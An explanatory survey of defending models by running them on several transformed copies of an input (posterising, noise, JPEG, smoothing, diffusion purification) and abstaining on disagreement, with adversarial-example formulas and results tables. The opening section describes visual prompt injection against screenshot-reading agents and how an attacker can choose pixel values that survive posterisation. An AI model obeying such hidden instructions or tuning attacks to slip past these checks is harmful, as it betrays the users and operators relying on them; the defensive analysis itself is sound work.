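# Consensus over transformed inputs: running a model on several altered copies and answering only when they agree

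## How a consensus over transformed inputs works

A consensus over transformed inputs is a check on a machine learning model's answer. The operator makes several altered copies of one input, runs the same model on each copy and compares the outputs. The system releases an answer only if the outputs agree. Otherwise, it sends the input to a person or another safeguard. Most of the research concerns images, and most of it treats the check as a defence against people who tamper with inputs.

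Chandwaney and Mukherjee, in *Mitigating Visual Prompt Injection via Image Manipulation and Consensus Evaluation*, propose such a check for software agents that work from screenshots. These agents use a vision-language model, which takes an image together with text and answers in text. An attacker can hide an instruction in the screenshot, for example in letters almost the colour of the background, so that a person overlooks it but the model reads it and acts on it. This is called visual prompt injection. The proposed system makes "sanitized" copies of the screenshot. It can posterise the image (reduce the number of brightness or colour levels) or convert it to pure black and white at some brightness cut-off. It then sends the original and the copies to the model in parallel. If the outputs disagree, the system treats this as a probable injection and raises a security flag or calls in the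 user.

Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255. If the background has brightness 250 and the hidden letters 247, posterising to eight levels, each 32 values wide, puts both in the top level, and the letters vanish. The model then follows the hidden instruction on the original but not on the copy, so the outputs differ. But if the attacker's image is slightly darker, with values of 225 and 222, the letters fall below the boundary between the top two levels, at 224. Posterising then puts them a whole level away from the background and makes them easier to read, so both runs may follow the instruction and agree. An instruction in plain black type survives all these transformations. The abstract describes a design and reports no experiment, so readers can't tell from it how many injections the check would catch or how many harmless screenshots it would stop.

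### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Hidden lettering is a fairly crude attack, since a person with a contrast slider could find it. Most of the research addresses a kind of tampering that leaves no message to find. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model errs. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, give the usual formal version. Take an image $x$ that a classifier $g$ labels correctly. The attacker looks for a second image $x'$ with

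$$g(x') \neq g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(x, x') \le \epsilon .$$

This is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label $t$, and the first condition becomes $g(x') = t$. The difference between the two images is the perturbation, $\Delta$ measures its size, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum size allowed. Researchers use this limit as a proxy because they want a change that a person would not notice or care about, and they have no good formula for that. Three measures of size are common.

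- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. An attacker under an $L_\infty$ cap may alter every pixel, each by a little.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that changed, by whatever amount.

The $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms can rank the same two attacks differently. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 brightness values. If an attacker shifts every value by 2, the perturbation has $L_\infty = 2$, $L_0 = 10{,}000$ and $L_2 = 200$. If the attacker instead shifts a single pixel by 200, $L_2$ is still 200, but $L_\infty$ is 200 and $L_0$ is 1. A claim that a defence holds against "small" perturbations therefore means little without a stated norm and a cap on its value.

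To find a perturbation, attackers usually exploit the way a classifier computes its answer. The network first produces a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then rescales the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive numbers that sum to one,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} ,$$

so that logits of 2, 1 and 0 become softmax probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. During training, a loss function $J$ measures how far these probabilities lie from the correct label $y$, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make $J$ smaller. An attacker runs the same machinery the other way. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, computes for every pixel whether raising its value would increase the loss, and then moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction does:

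$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(g(x), y)\big).$$

The attack changes each pixel only slightly, but these thousands of small changes all increase the loss. Later attacks take many small steps instead of one large one, or search for the smallest perturbation that still changes the label.

Cosine similarity also matters for vision-language models, which have no fixed list of classes. These models represent each image or piece of text as an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and inputs with related content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Attackers can target the embedding directly by altering an image's pixels until its embedding is close to that of something the image does not show.

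### The hypothesis behind the method

The approach relies on the hypothesis that transforming an input damages the attacker's change more than the input's content. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after mild blurring or with fewer colours. The attacker's perturbation is fitted to the exact pixel values of one image, so disturbing those values may ruin it. Xu and colleagues argue that images have far more possible pixel values than anyone needs to recognise an object, and that attackers can exploit the surplus. Their method, feature squeezing, removes some of this surplus by reducing colour depth or smoothing neighbouring pixels, which merges many slightly different images into one.

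*Breaking the Illusion* (2026) directly measures how blurring changes the embeddings of clean and attacked images. The cosine similarity between an image and its blurred copy was 0.77 for clean images and 0.13 for attacked ones, a wide gap consistent with the hypothesis. Blurring still changed the clean images' embeddings considerably. *Breaking the Illusion* treats this as a drawback and prefers a variational autoencoder with sampling, a generative method that disturbed clean images less.

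Older results on classifiers also fit the hypothesis. In 2017 Xu and colleagues compared predictions on original and squeezed images under eleven attacks. They flagged 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 85% on the photo collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while also flagging around 5% of legitimate images. But they generated these attacks without regard to the defence. The main weakness of the hypothesis seems to be that it describes perturbations made with no transformation in mind, and an attacker who knows the transformations can look for a perturbation that survives them. Xu and colleagues offered no guarantee against such an attacker, and *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) soon described adversarial examples that kept their wrong label, and a low score, after squeezing.

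There is also no settled explanation of why transforming an input sometimes disrupts an adversarial perturbation. *Localize and Neutralize* argues that most existing defences for multimodal models lack a principled understanding of the mechanism. Its partial explanation is that successful attacks depend on a small subset of image tokens, the units into which the model divides a picture. If that holds generally, a transformation applied uniformly to the whole image mostly alters regions that carry no attack, degrading their content without helping the defence.

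### The procedure step by step

The model is $f$, the input is $x$ and the transformations are $T_1, \dots, T_K$. One of the transformations is often the identity, which leaves the input unchanged. Each transformation has a strength, a setting that controls how much it changes the input. For posterising, this is the number of brightness levels that remain.

1. Apply each transformation to get the variants $T_1(x), \dots, T_K(x)$.
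2. Run the model on each variant separately and collect the outputs $f(T_1(x)), \dots, f(T_K(x))$. An output may be a label, a vector of probabilities, an embedding or a text.
3. Compute a disagreement score $s$, a number that grows as the outputs move apart.
4. Compare $s$ with a threshold $\tau$. If $s \le \tau$, release an answer. If $s > \tau$, abstain: return no answer and flag the input.

Steps 3 and 4 are the work of the adjudicator, a term from software engineering for the component that decides on a result from several candidate results. The simplest score comes from *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), which uses the original and one squeezed variant and adds up the absolute differences between their probabilities:

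$$s = \lVert f(x) - f(T(x)) \rVert_1 .$$

On an ordinary image, a classifier with two classes might give probabilities of (0.90, 0.10) for the original and (0.85, 0.15) for the variant, for a score of 0.10. On an attacked image, it might give (0.05, 0.95) and (0.80, 0.20), for a score of 1.50 out of a possible 2. Any threshold between these two scores separates the images. In practice, the scores of ordinary and attacked inputs overlap, so whatever threshold the operator chooses will reject some ordinary inputs and accept some attacked ones.

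*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* warns that relying on the model's answer for the squeezed image alone could give attackers new ways to fool the model. They would need to mislead it only on that image, whereas a comparison requires them to mislead it on both the original and the squeezed image, in compatible ways. But a comparison of two runs can expose a conflict without showing which run is right. Some systems also try to recover the correct answer from an attacked image, as Kadvil and Tal (2026) do for large vision-language models in *VALD*.

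Four results are possible.

| Result | What happened | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer released | The variants' outputs agree and are correct | Coverage, the share of inputs that receive an answer |
| Wrong answer released | The outputs agree on an error | Also coverage, which is why high coverage proves little by itself |
| Ordinary input flagged | Nobody tampered with the input, but the outputs differ | False flag rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the adjudicator flags |
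| Attack flagged | The attack changed some outputs and left others alone | Detection rate, the share of successful attacks that the adjudicator flags |

The detection rate counts only successful attacks, because an attack that leaves the model's answer unchanged does no damage. Flagging an ordinary input can still be useful, since the model may have been wrong about a blurry or ambiguous picture and a reviewer can catch the mistake.

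Engineers who build redundant software have long had names for most of these cases. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of a textbook on software fault tolerance, calls two or more matching wrong results "similar errors" and classes the outcome as an undetectable failure. An adjudicator that checks only for agreement cannot catch these errors. The chapter also explains how fault-free components can fail to agree. Suppose three correct programs compute a quantity with slightly different rounding. If the quantity lies near a cut-off, two programs may take one branch and the third the other, and their final results may be far apart. Similarly, a harmless transformation can change the class a model assigns to an ordinary image that lies near the border between two classes.

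Rounding the numbers first does not solve this. The chapter cites a theorem by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson that no rule for shortening numbers gives the same result for every pair of close numbers, unless it maps all numbers to one constant. Posterisation is such a rule, so wherever one places the levels, some pairs of neighbouring brightness values fall on opposite sides of a boundary, as 222 and 225 did in the screenshot.

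### Data diversity, the older idea

The scheme is older than adversarial examples. In *Data Diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1986) were concerned with avionics and life support, where neither proofs nor testing could rule out remaining bugs. They observed that programs often fail only on particular combinations of values, and that some applications allow the same input to be expressed in many logically equivalent ways. A program that fails on one input may therefore well succeed on an equivalent input just outside the region of failure. Ammann and Knight proposed running the same software on a set of related inputs and using a decision algorithm to determine the output. They called generating the alternative inputs re-expression.

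The decision algorithm comes in two forms, which Ammann and Knight modelled and tried out in a pilot study (*Data diversity*, 1988). In a retry block, the program runs on the original input and an acceptance test examines the result. If the result fails, the program runs again on a re-expressed input, repeating until a result passes or time runs out. In N-copy programming, N copies of the program run on N re-expressed inputs and a voter compares the results. A consensus over transformed inputs is close to N-copy programming, except that the voter may return no answer. An acceptance test is harder to carry over to a model. A program can check whether a list is in order, but there is usually no easy way to check whether "dog" is the right label for a picture.

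*Software Diversity and Fault-Tolerance*, by Rodriguez Retamosa and Saadatmand, describes a trade-off between exact and approximate re-expression that also applies to images. Exact re-expression preserves all the information in the input, so correct runs should produce identical outputs, and any difference indicates an error. But it gives less flexibility to avoid whatever caused the failure. Approximate re-expression, such as dropping decimal places, is easier to produce and more likely to move the input out of the failure region, but correct runs may then differ. Blurring and posterising are approximate. Stronger blurring or posterising is more likely to remove the attacker's perturbation, but also more likely to remove the fine detail the model needs to answer correctly.

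Data diversity runs one program on altered inputs, whereas N-version programming runs several programs on the same input. Independent teams write the programs to one specification, and a voter picks the result. The hope is that the teams make different mistakes, but they tend to fail together on the parts of a problem that are hard for everyone. Rodriguez Retamosa and Saadatmand note that two versions are enough to detect an error, while masking it takes at least three, and the same numbers apply to variants of an image.

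The machine learning counterpart of N-version programming is an ensemble of models that differ in type or training data. *Supervised Learning via Ensembles of Diverse Functional Representations* (2024) distinguishes hard voting, in which each model casts one vote for a class, from soft voting, which averages the models' probabilities. An ensemble requires training and maintaining several models, whereas a consensus over transformed inputs needs only one, and an operator can add it to a model that someone else trained. However, if the single model makes an error that doesn't depend on blur or colour depth, it will make the same error in every run.

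Something has to vary between the runs. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) discusses two identical neural networks that receive the same input and report to a voter. Their outputs should always match, so the voter would catch only random hardware faults. The experiment therefore used two networks that stored their numbers at different precision, and its voter could return "undecided" as well as "right" or "wrong".

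*Security through Redundant Data Diversity* (Nguyen-Tuong, Evans, Knight and colleagues, 2008) applied data diversity to attacks rather than accidental faults. Like Ammann and Knight's report, it came from the University of Virginia, and Evans later co-wrote *Feature Squeezing*. The 2008 paper replaced the majority vote with a stricter rule that treated any divergence between copies as a security violation. Its test case was the Apache web server. Unix systems identify users by number, and root, the administrator with full access, is number 0. One copy of the server stored these numbers unchanged. The other flipped every bit except the highest before storing them, and flipped them back before use. Both copies received the same requests. If an attacker overwrites the stored number with 0, the first copy treats the attacker as root, but the second decodes the 0 into a different number, and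 the monitor raises an alarm.

The strength of this design lies in a condition that anyone can verify. With $R_0^{-1}$ and $R_1^{-1}$ for the two decoding rules,

$$R_0^{-1}(x) \neq R_1^{-1}(x) \quad \text{for every } x .$$

No injected value can mean the same thing to both copies. This guarantee assumes that the attacker overwrites the whole number, and an attacker who could change the highest bit by itself would escape detection. False alarms also occur, for instance when the operating system interrupts the two copies at different moments. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) later described adversarial examples in the same terms, as input faults that a network should tolerate. But blurring and posterising provide no comparable guarantee. For a given image, there may be a single perturbation that leads the model to the same wrong answer on every variant, and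 how hard it is to find depends on the transformations the operator chose.

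## Making the variants with noise, compression and projection

According to Xu and colleagues, a transformation should undo an attack and leave the model's output on ordinary inputs unchanged. Adjusting the transformation's strength improves one but worsens the other. All the transformations below act on pixels. A vision-language model turns altered pixels into altered image tokens, so an operator can use these transformations with it too, without modifying the model.

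### Gaussian noise

The simplest variant is the input plus random noise,

$$T_\sigma(x) = x + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

which means that every brightness value moves by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The strength is $\sigma$. Each draw produces a new variant, so a single setting supplies as many variants as the operator can afford to run.

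Adding noise $\eta$ to an attacked image $x + \delta$ does not remove the attacker's perturbation $\delta$, since the variant is $x + \delta + \eta$. A geometric model from *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) helps to show when noise can still work. In this model, harmful directions around an image are rare, and the classifier errs once a perturbation moves the image more than some distance $\gamma$ along one of them. To test the model, Yuezhang and Wei rotated perturbations of fixed length from random directions towards the adversarial one on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For most images, accuracy dropped abruptly at some angle, as the model predicts.

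A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ has a length of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.1$, roughly the length of the attacks in that study. But the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so it typically moves the image by only about 0.02 along the attacker's direction. Mild noise may therefore undo an attack that barely crossed the class boundary, but it should leave most others in place. Mild noise also has a drawback. Yuezhang and Wei found a small group of images so close to a class boundary that random noise of the attack's size changed their label.

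### Bit-depth reduction

Bit-depth reduction is a form of posterising. For $i$ bits and pixel values between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues use

$$T_i(x) = \frac{\operatorname{round}\big((2^i - 1)\,x\big)}{2^i - 1} .$$

One bit leaves only black and white. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, four bits leave 16 levels spaced 17 apart, and five bits leave 32 levels spaced about 8 apart.

Rounding works best when ordinary pixel values are far from the rounding cut-offs. Handwritten digits are close to ideal, since most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With the cut-off at 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.30 cannot flip any pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. On MNIST, the one-bit filter raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against an $L_\infty$ attack by Carlini and Wagner, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.43% to 99.33%.

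Photographs are harder to clean by rounding because their pixel values are spread over the whole range. Suppose an attacker brightens every pixel by 2, and the pixels are then rounded to levels 17 apart. If the values are evenly spread, about 2 in 17 pixels cross a rounding threshold and jump by the full 17, so the average shift is still 2. But rounding turns a fine, coordinated shift into scattered jumps, which may be enough to spoil a perturbation fitted to exact pixel values.

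On CIFAR-10, the strength of the transformation greatly affected how many attacked images the classifier labelled correctly. Without any transformation, it labelled 94.84% of ordinary test images correctly and none of the images altered by one of Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attacks. Reducing colour to five bits raised accuracy on the attacked images to 40% and left accuracy on ordinary images at 94.55%. With four-bit colour, the figures were 84% and 93.11%.

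### Median smoothing and non-local means

An attacker under an $L_0$ limit may change only a few pixels, and therefore tends to change each one a lot. Rounding can't undo a change from dark to white, but a median filter can. It slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. If a 2×2 window contains 12, 13, 14 and 250, the two middle values are 13 and 14. Xu and colleagues take the greater, so the output is 14 and the outlier is gone. The filter would not remove a change that raised all four values by 3, because the median would also rise by 3. The width of the window sets the strength of the filter.

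Non-local means, the other smoothing method in their experiments, takes each small patch of the image, searches a larger area for similar patches, and replaces the patch's centre with a weighted average of them. This preserves the edges of objects and removes the perturbation if it averages to zero across those patches. The settings are the search area size, the patch size and the filter strength.

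The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each attack column uses 100 images, so one percentage point corresponds to one image. The last column gives the average over eleven attacks.

| Transformation | Ordinary images | $L_2$ attack (Carlini and Wagner) | $L_0$ attack (Carlini and Wagner) | Fast gradient sign ($L_\infty$) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 2.27% |
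| 5-bit colour | 94.55% | 40% | 0% | 17% | 20.55% |
| 4-bit colour | 93.11% | 84% | 7% | 21% | 44.82% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 84% | 11% | 27% | 53.00% |
| 2×2 median | 89.29% | 87% | 88% | 38% | 77.27% |

The median filter recovers the most accuracy on attacked images but loses the most on clean ones. It also did well against several attacks that change nearly every pixel, which the four-pixel example would not suggest. Presumably those perturbations alternate between brighter and darker from one pixel to the next, so taking the median of neighbouring pixels removes much of them. No transformation did well against the fast gradient sign method, which makes larger changes than the attacks that search for a minimal perturbation.

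A stronger transformation doesn't always recover more accuracy. On ImageNet, widening the median window from 2×2 to 3×3 lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 65.40% to 62.10%, and average accuracy on attacked images from 68.11% to 67.22%. The wider filter was apparently erasing detail that the classifier needed to recognise the object.

### JPEG compression

JPEG compression also uses rounding, but on frequencies instead of pixels. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) breaks JPEG compression into four steps.

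1. Convert the colours into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Store the colour channels at lower resolution, since people see brightness more sharply than colour.
3. Cut each channel into small blocks, normally 8×8 pixels, and apply the discrete cosine transform. This rewrites a block as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone up to a fine checkerboard. A coefficient gives the amount of each pattern.
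4. Quantise the coefficients, which means dividing each one by a step size $q$ and rounding to a whole number.

Decompression multiplies by $q$ again, so a coefficient $c$ comes back as

$$c' = q \cdot \operatorname{round}(c / q) .$$

The rounding steps are larger for fine patterns than for coarse ones, and a lower quality setting makes them all larger. Suppose a fine pattern has coefficient 1 in the clean image and the attacker raises it to 6. With a step of 20, both values round to 0, so compression removes the change. If the attacker raises it to 14 instead, it rounds to 20, and compression makes the change larger. Fine patterns usually have coefficients close to zero in ordinary photographs, so compression tends to remove small changes to them and keep large ones.

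In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested compression on ImageNet with an older network called OverFeat. They attacked the images using the fast gradient sign method, with changes of 1, 5 or 10 brightness steps per pixel, and then compressed them at quality 75. The network was right on 58% of clean images. The attacks cut this to 23%, 11% and 9% respectively, and compression raised it to 48%, 26% and 17%. In one case, the network recognised an agama, a kind of lizard, with probability 0.99, called the attacked image a rock crab with probability 0.93, and returned to "agama" with probability 0.96 after compression. Even the largest perturbations were barely visible, so compression became much less effective before a person would easily notice the changes.

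Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any change of the same size would help as much as compression. They took the pixel changes that compression had made to an attacked image, shuffled them to random positions and added them to the attacked image. For the smallest attack, accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, whereas real compression had raised it to 48%. The direction of the change therefore matters, not only its size. They suggested that JPEG acts roughly as a projection. Most photographs in the training data had been through JPEG at some point, an adversarial perturbation generally pushes an image out of the set of JPEG images, and recompression moves it back in. Recompression does not remove any part of the perturbation that lies within that set. They offered this as a hypothesis and said they did not yet understand why compression reverses small perturbations.

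Das and colleagues varied the JPEG quality setting on CIFAR-10 and on images of German traffic signs. Lowering the quality reduced the attacks' success at first, but past some point success rose again, probably because the compression had begun to add blocky artefacts. The small CIFAR-10 images suffered more from this than the larger traffic signs. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for a minimal $L_2$ change, most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came at quality 100, where quantisation does very little. Das and colleagues suspect that DeepFool's changes are mainly in the colour channels, which JPEG shrinks at every quality. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurakin and others in which the much lower quality of 10 undid at most 30% of successful fast gradient sign attacks that changed pixels by up to 16 brightness steps.

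Das and colleagues then retrained the network on compressed images, once for each quality from 100 down to 20 in steps of 10. Each of the nine resulting models classified copies of the input at all nine qualities, and the label with the most of the 81 votes won. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 28.97% to 79.57% under the fast gradient sign method, from 27.44% to 82.71% under DeepFool, and slightly, from 82.88% to 83.19%, on ordinary images. But the attacks targeted only the original network, and because the training, compression and voting all changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the vote contributed.

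### Cropping, reconstruction and quilting

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG compression at quality 75 and reduction to 3-bit colour with three transformations that rearrange or rebuild the image.

Cropping and rescaling cuts random squares out of the image and enlarges them. Guo and colleagues took 30 crops of 90×90 pixels from a 224×224 image, enlarged each to full size and averaged the predictions. Cropping leaves the perturbation in the picture but moves and stretches it, which matters if the attack depends on position and scale.

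Total variation minimisation drops about half the pixel values at random and fills in the simplest image that agrees with the rest. With a mask $m$ that is 1 where a value stays and 0 where it goes, the new image $z$ is the solution of

$$\min_z \; \lVert m \odot (z - x) \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The strength is $\lambda$, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother image.

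Image quilting replaces each 5×5 patch of the picture with a similar one from a library of a million patches, all taken from untampered images, so no pixel of the result comes from the attacker. The attacker still influences which patches the algorithm picks.

A network trained in the normal way was right on 76% of clean images. On attacked images, it was right 40–60% of the time with averaging over crops, and 30–40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. Cropping may have done better partly because the network had seen cropped images in training but never quilted ones. Quilting also severely reduced accuracy on ordinary images, but retraining the network on quilted images recovered most of the loss, bringing accuracy to about 70%. The retrained network also withstood 80–90% of attacks, though the attacker had prepared these on a different network and didn't know about the defence.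 An operator who can't retrain the model therefore has far fewer transformations to choose from, and probably can't use heavy reconstruction.

### Projection by principal components, autoencoders and generative networks

If JPEG moves images towards a set of typical images by accident, one can also learn such a set from data and project onto it on purpose. The oldest tool for this is principal component analysis. It takes a collection of ordinary images and finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on. To project an image, keep only its first $k$ components:

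$$T_k(x) = \mu + U_k U_k^{\top} (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average image and the columns of $U_k$ are the first $k$ directions. The strength is $k$, and a smaller $k$ removes more. A perturbation $\delta$ comes out as $U_k U_k^{\top} \delta$, the part of it that lies along the directions kept. With $k = 100$ on CIFAR-10, random noise would keep only about $\sqrt{100/3072} \approx 18\%$ of its length. An attack that happens to lie along those directions would keep all of it, and fine detail in ordinary images suffers like the noise.

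Xu and colleagues describe a defence by Bhagoji and others that passes the $k$ components themselves to the classifier. This loses the layout of the image, so a convolutional network, which detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, can no longer process it. Converting the components back into pixels, as in the formula above, avoids this problem.

An autoencoder also projects the image, but onto a curved surface instead of a flat one. Its encoder network compresses the image into a shorter code, and its decoder network expands the code back into an image. Training on ordinary images makes the output match the input as closely as the short code permits. The defender controls how strongly the image is altered mainly by choosing the length of the code. Meng and Chen's MagNet (2017) places such an autoencoder in front of an unchanged classifier. It also compares the classifier's predictions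 on the original and rebuilt images, much as Xu and colleagues do with their squeezers. The main difference is that MagNet's filter has to be trained, unlike rounding and median smoothing. A learned filter can also add a weakness. Dziugaite and colleagues cite earlier work by Gu and Rigazio in which an autoencoder removed adversarial noise well, but the autoencoder and classifier together were even easier to attack than the classifier alone.

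Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa proposed in 2018, relies on a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a random vector $z$ into a realistic image. For a given input $x$, it searches for the vector whose image comes closest,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 ,$$

and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. The search starts from several random vectors and improves each one step by step. The classifier therefore only ever sees images that the generator can draw. If the generator can't draw a particular ordinary input, the classifier receives a picture of something else, which makes the method riskier on varied photographs than on digits. The number of search steps acts as the strength setting in reverse. Too few steps give a poor likeness, while many steps may let the generator imitate part of the perturbation.

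### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, uses one to purify an existing image. It first adds noise up to a chosen step $t$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so the image fades as the noise takes over. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step until it arrives at a clean-looking picture. The noise is meant to drown the attacker's small changes but leave the larger shapes, from which the model redraws the detail. The strength is $t$. At a low $t$ the perturbation survives, and at a high $t$ the model may redraw the dog as a different animal.

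Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, although Nie and colleagues had described their purified images as matching the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, purification raised the average $L_2$ distance from the originals from 1.077 to 3.641 and lowered a measure of visual similarity from 0.965 to 0.796. The same thing happened with other attacks, on ImageNet, and with plain random noise in place of an attack.

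Yuezhang and Wei argue that purification can help, even though it moves images further from the clean original, because it compresses the differences between them. They purified a clean image and many slightly altered copies of it, using the same random draws each time. Before purification, the copies were about 1.0 from their common centre. Afterwards, they were 0.24 from a new centre, which was close to the purified clean image and some way from the clean image itself. The classifier therefore receives nearly the same input for each copy and gives the same answer, which is right if the new centre still lies in the right class.

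Stronger purification also compresses the differences between images more. Yuezhang and Wei define the compression rate as the distance between two images after purification divided by the distance before. The rate fell from 0.552 at step 10 to 0.299 at step 50 and 0.201 at step 150, and robust accuracy with fixed random draws rose as the rate fell over this range. Purification also alters clean images, so some of them change class. At step 100, the classifier labelled 86.0% of clean images correctly.

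Purifying one image repeatedly with fresh random draws scattered the results at an average distance of 3.28 from their centre, and the directions in which different draws moved the image had a correlation of only 0.22. Yuezhang and Wei estimate that the purifier's own randomness affects the output about 170 times as much as a perturbation of the input does. Two purified variants can therefore look quite different even when nobody has tampered with the input. It would be pointless for an adjudicator to compare their pixels, and even their labels may differ for reasons unrelated to an attack.

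### Smoothing a perturbation or restoring the image

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of purifier by mapping how each responds to small changes. They added random noise of 16 brightness steps to an image, ran the purifier and recorded how much each output pixel changed from its value without the noise. They did this with five noise patterns and sorted the pixels into three groups. A pixel counts as purified if its output hardly changed in any of the five runs. It counts as smooth if its output changed in the same direction every time, even though the noise at that pixel was positive in some runs and negative in others. The remaining pixels count as sensitive, because their output still depends on the noise.

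The maps show many smooth pixels and fewer purified ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often flattens it into a consistent shift. This agrees with Yuezhang and Wei's finding that altered copies gather around a new point. But the count of smooth pixels for random purifiers may be too high, because all five responses are measured against the same baseline, an average of ten purifier runs. If the output varied by chance alone, the baseline would be the lowest or highest of the six averages a third of the time, and all five responses would then have the same sign.

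Response maps on a clean input show that a mean filter, Gaussian blur and JPEG stay close to the identity map, so the output looks like the input with some detail missing. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even when there is nothing to remove, but this did not reduce accuracy more on ordinary images. The next table uses images that the ResNet-50 classifier labelled correctly without a purifier. The attack changed pixels by at most 4 brightness steps and did not account for the purifier.

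| Purifier | Setting | Ordinary images still correct | Attacked images wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 5×5 window | 87.0% | 31.4% |
| Noise, then Gaussian blur | noise of 0.015, 5×5 window | 89.0% | 32.8% |
| JPEG | quality 20 | 89.4% | 19.4% |
| DiffPure | 150 steps | 95.2% | 6.0% |

The last column includes errors that the purifier causes by itself. DiffPure got 4.8% of the ordinary images wrong, so the attack may have added little to its 6.0%, whereas the mean filter's 31.4% is far above the 13.0% of ordinary images it got wrong. DiffPure probably does better because a diffusion model replaces lost detail with plausible detail that the classifier can use, while a blur only removes detail. But each method was tested at a single setting, and the settings for the simple filters were strong. JPEG, for example, would do less harm at quality 75 than at quality 20. The figures also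 don't cover attackers who prepare for the purifier, against whom all of these methods did much worse.

### Choosing a set

An operator running three variants might use one transformation at three strengths or three different transformations. Using several strengths helps when the size of the perturbation is unknown, because a mild setting does little damage to ordinary inputs and a harsher one catches attacks that the mild one misses. It doesn't help if the transformation misses an attack at every strength. When Xu and colleagues used their squeezers to detect attacks on CIFAR-10, no bit depth from one to five caught more than about 4% of the examples from JSMA, an $L_0$ attack, while a 2×2 median filter caught over 80%.

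Two strengths of the same transformation can also overlap in what they remove. Posterising to 8 levels puts boundaries at every multiple of 32, and posterising to 16 levels puts them at every multiple of 16, which includes all the multiples of 32. Hidden letters that stay distinct from their background at 8 levels therefore stay distinct at 16, so the finer variant adds no new chance of removing them.

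The strength of a transformation needs tuning for how well the comparison detects attacks. With thresholds chosen to flag about 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a single variant with 5-bit colour caught 31% of successful attacks, one with 4-bit colour caught 45%, and one with 1-bit colour caught 1%. One-bit colour changes a photograph so much that predictions shift on ordinary images too, so the threshold has to be set almost to its maximum to avoid flagging too many of them.

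Combining different kinds of variant works best when each catches attacks that the others miss. On MNIST, one-bit colour alone caught 90.3% of successful attacks, mostly missing an $L_0$ attack, and adding a 2×2 median filter raised this to 98.2%. On ImageNet, 5-bit colour, a median filter and non-local means together caught 85.9%, against 81.6% for the median filter alone. On CIFAR-10, a similar trio caught 84.5%, against 83.6% for the median filter alone, so two extra runs per image raised detection by less than one percentage point. An extra variant can also reduce detection of a particular attack, because it adds another chance for the outputs on ordinary images to differ, which pushes the threshold up. On ImageNet, the trio caught one $L_2$ attack 91.5% of the time, against 95.7% for 5-bit colour alone.

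Guo and colleagues found similarly modest gains when they averaged predictions. Adding total variation minimisation and cropping to quilting improved accuracy by 1–2 percentage points. In the maps from Wang and colleagues, every pair of purifiers, including a plain filter paired with a diffusion model, had overlapping sensitive regions. Transformations that work differently can evidently make the same mistakes, so their names are a poor guide to how diverse a set is. A better test is to run the candidates on the operator's own ordinary and attacked inputs and count how often they fail on the same ones.

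Nearly identical variants add little. If the difference between JPEG copies at qualities 75 and 74 is too small to affect the model's output, the second run repeats the first answer, right or wrong. The extra run uses more compute and makes the answer look better supported, but it adds no information. Fresh noise draws at a low $\sigma$ have much the same problem, because each leaves the attacker's perturbation in place. Fresh draws from a diffusion purifier produce different images, but the same model redraws them each time, with the same biases.

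## Measuring agreement on labels, probabilities and logits

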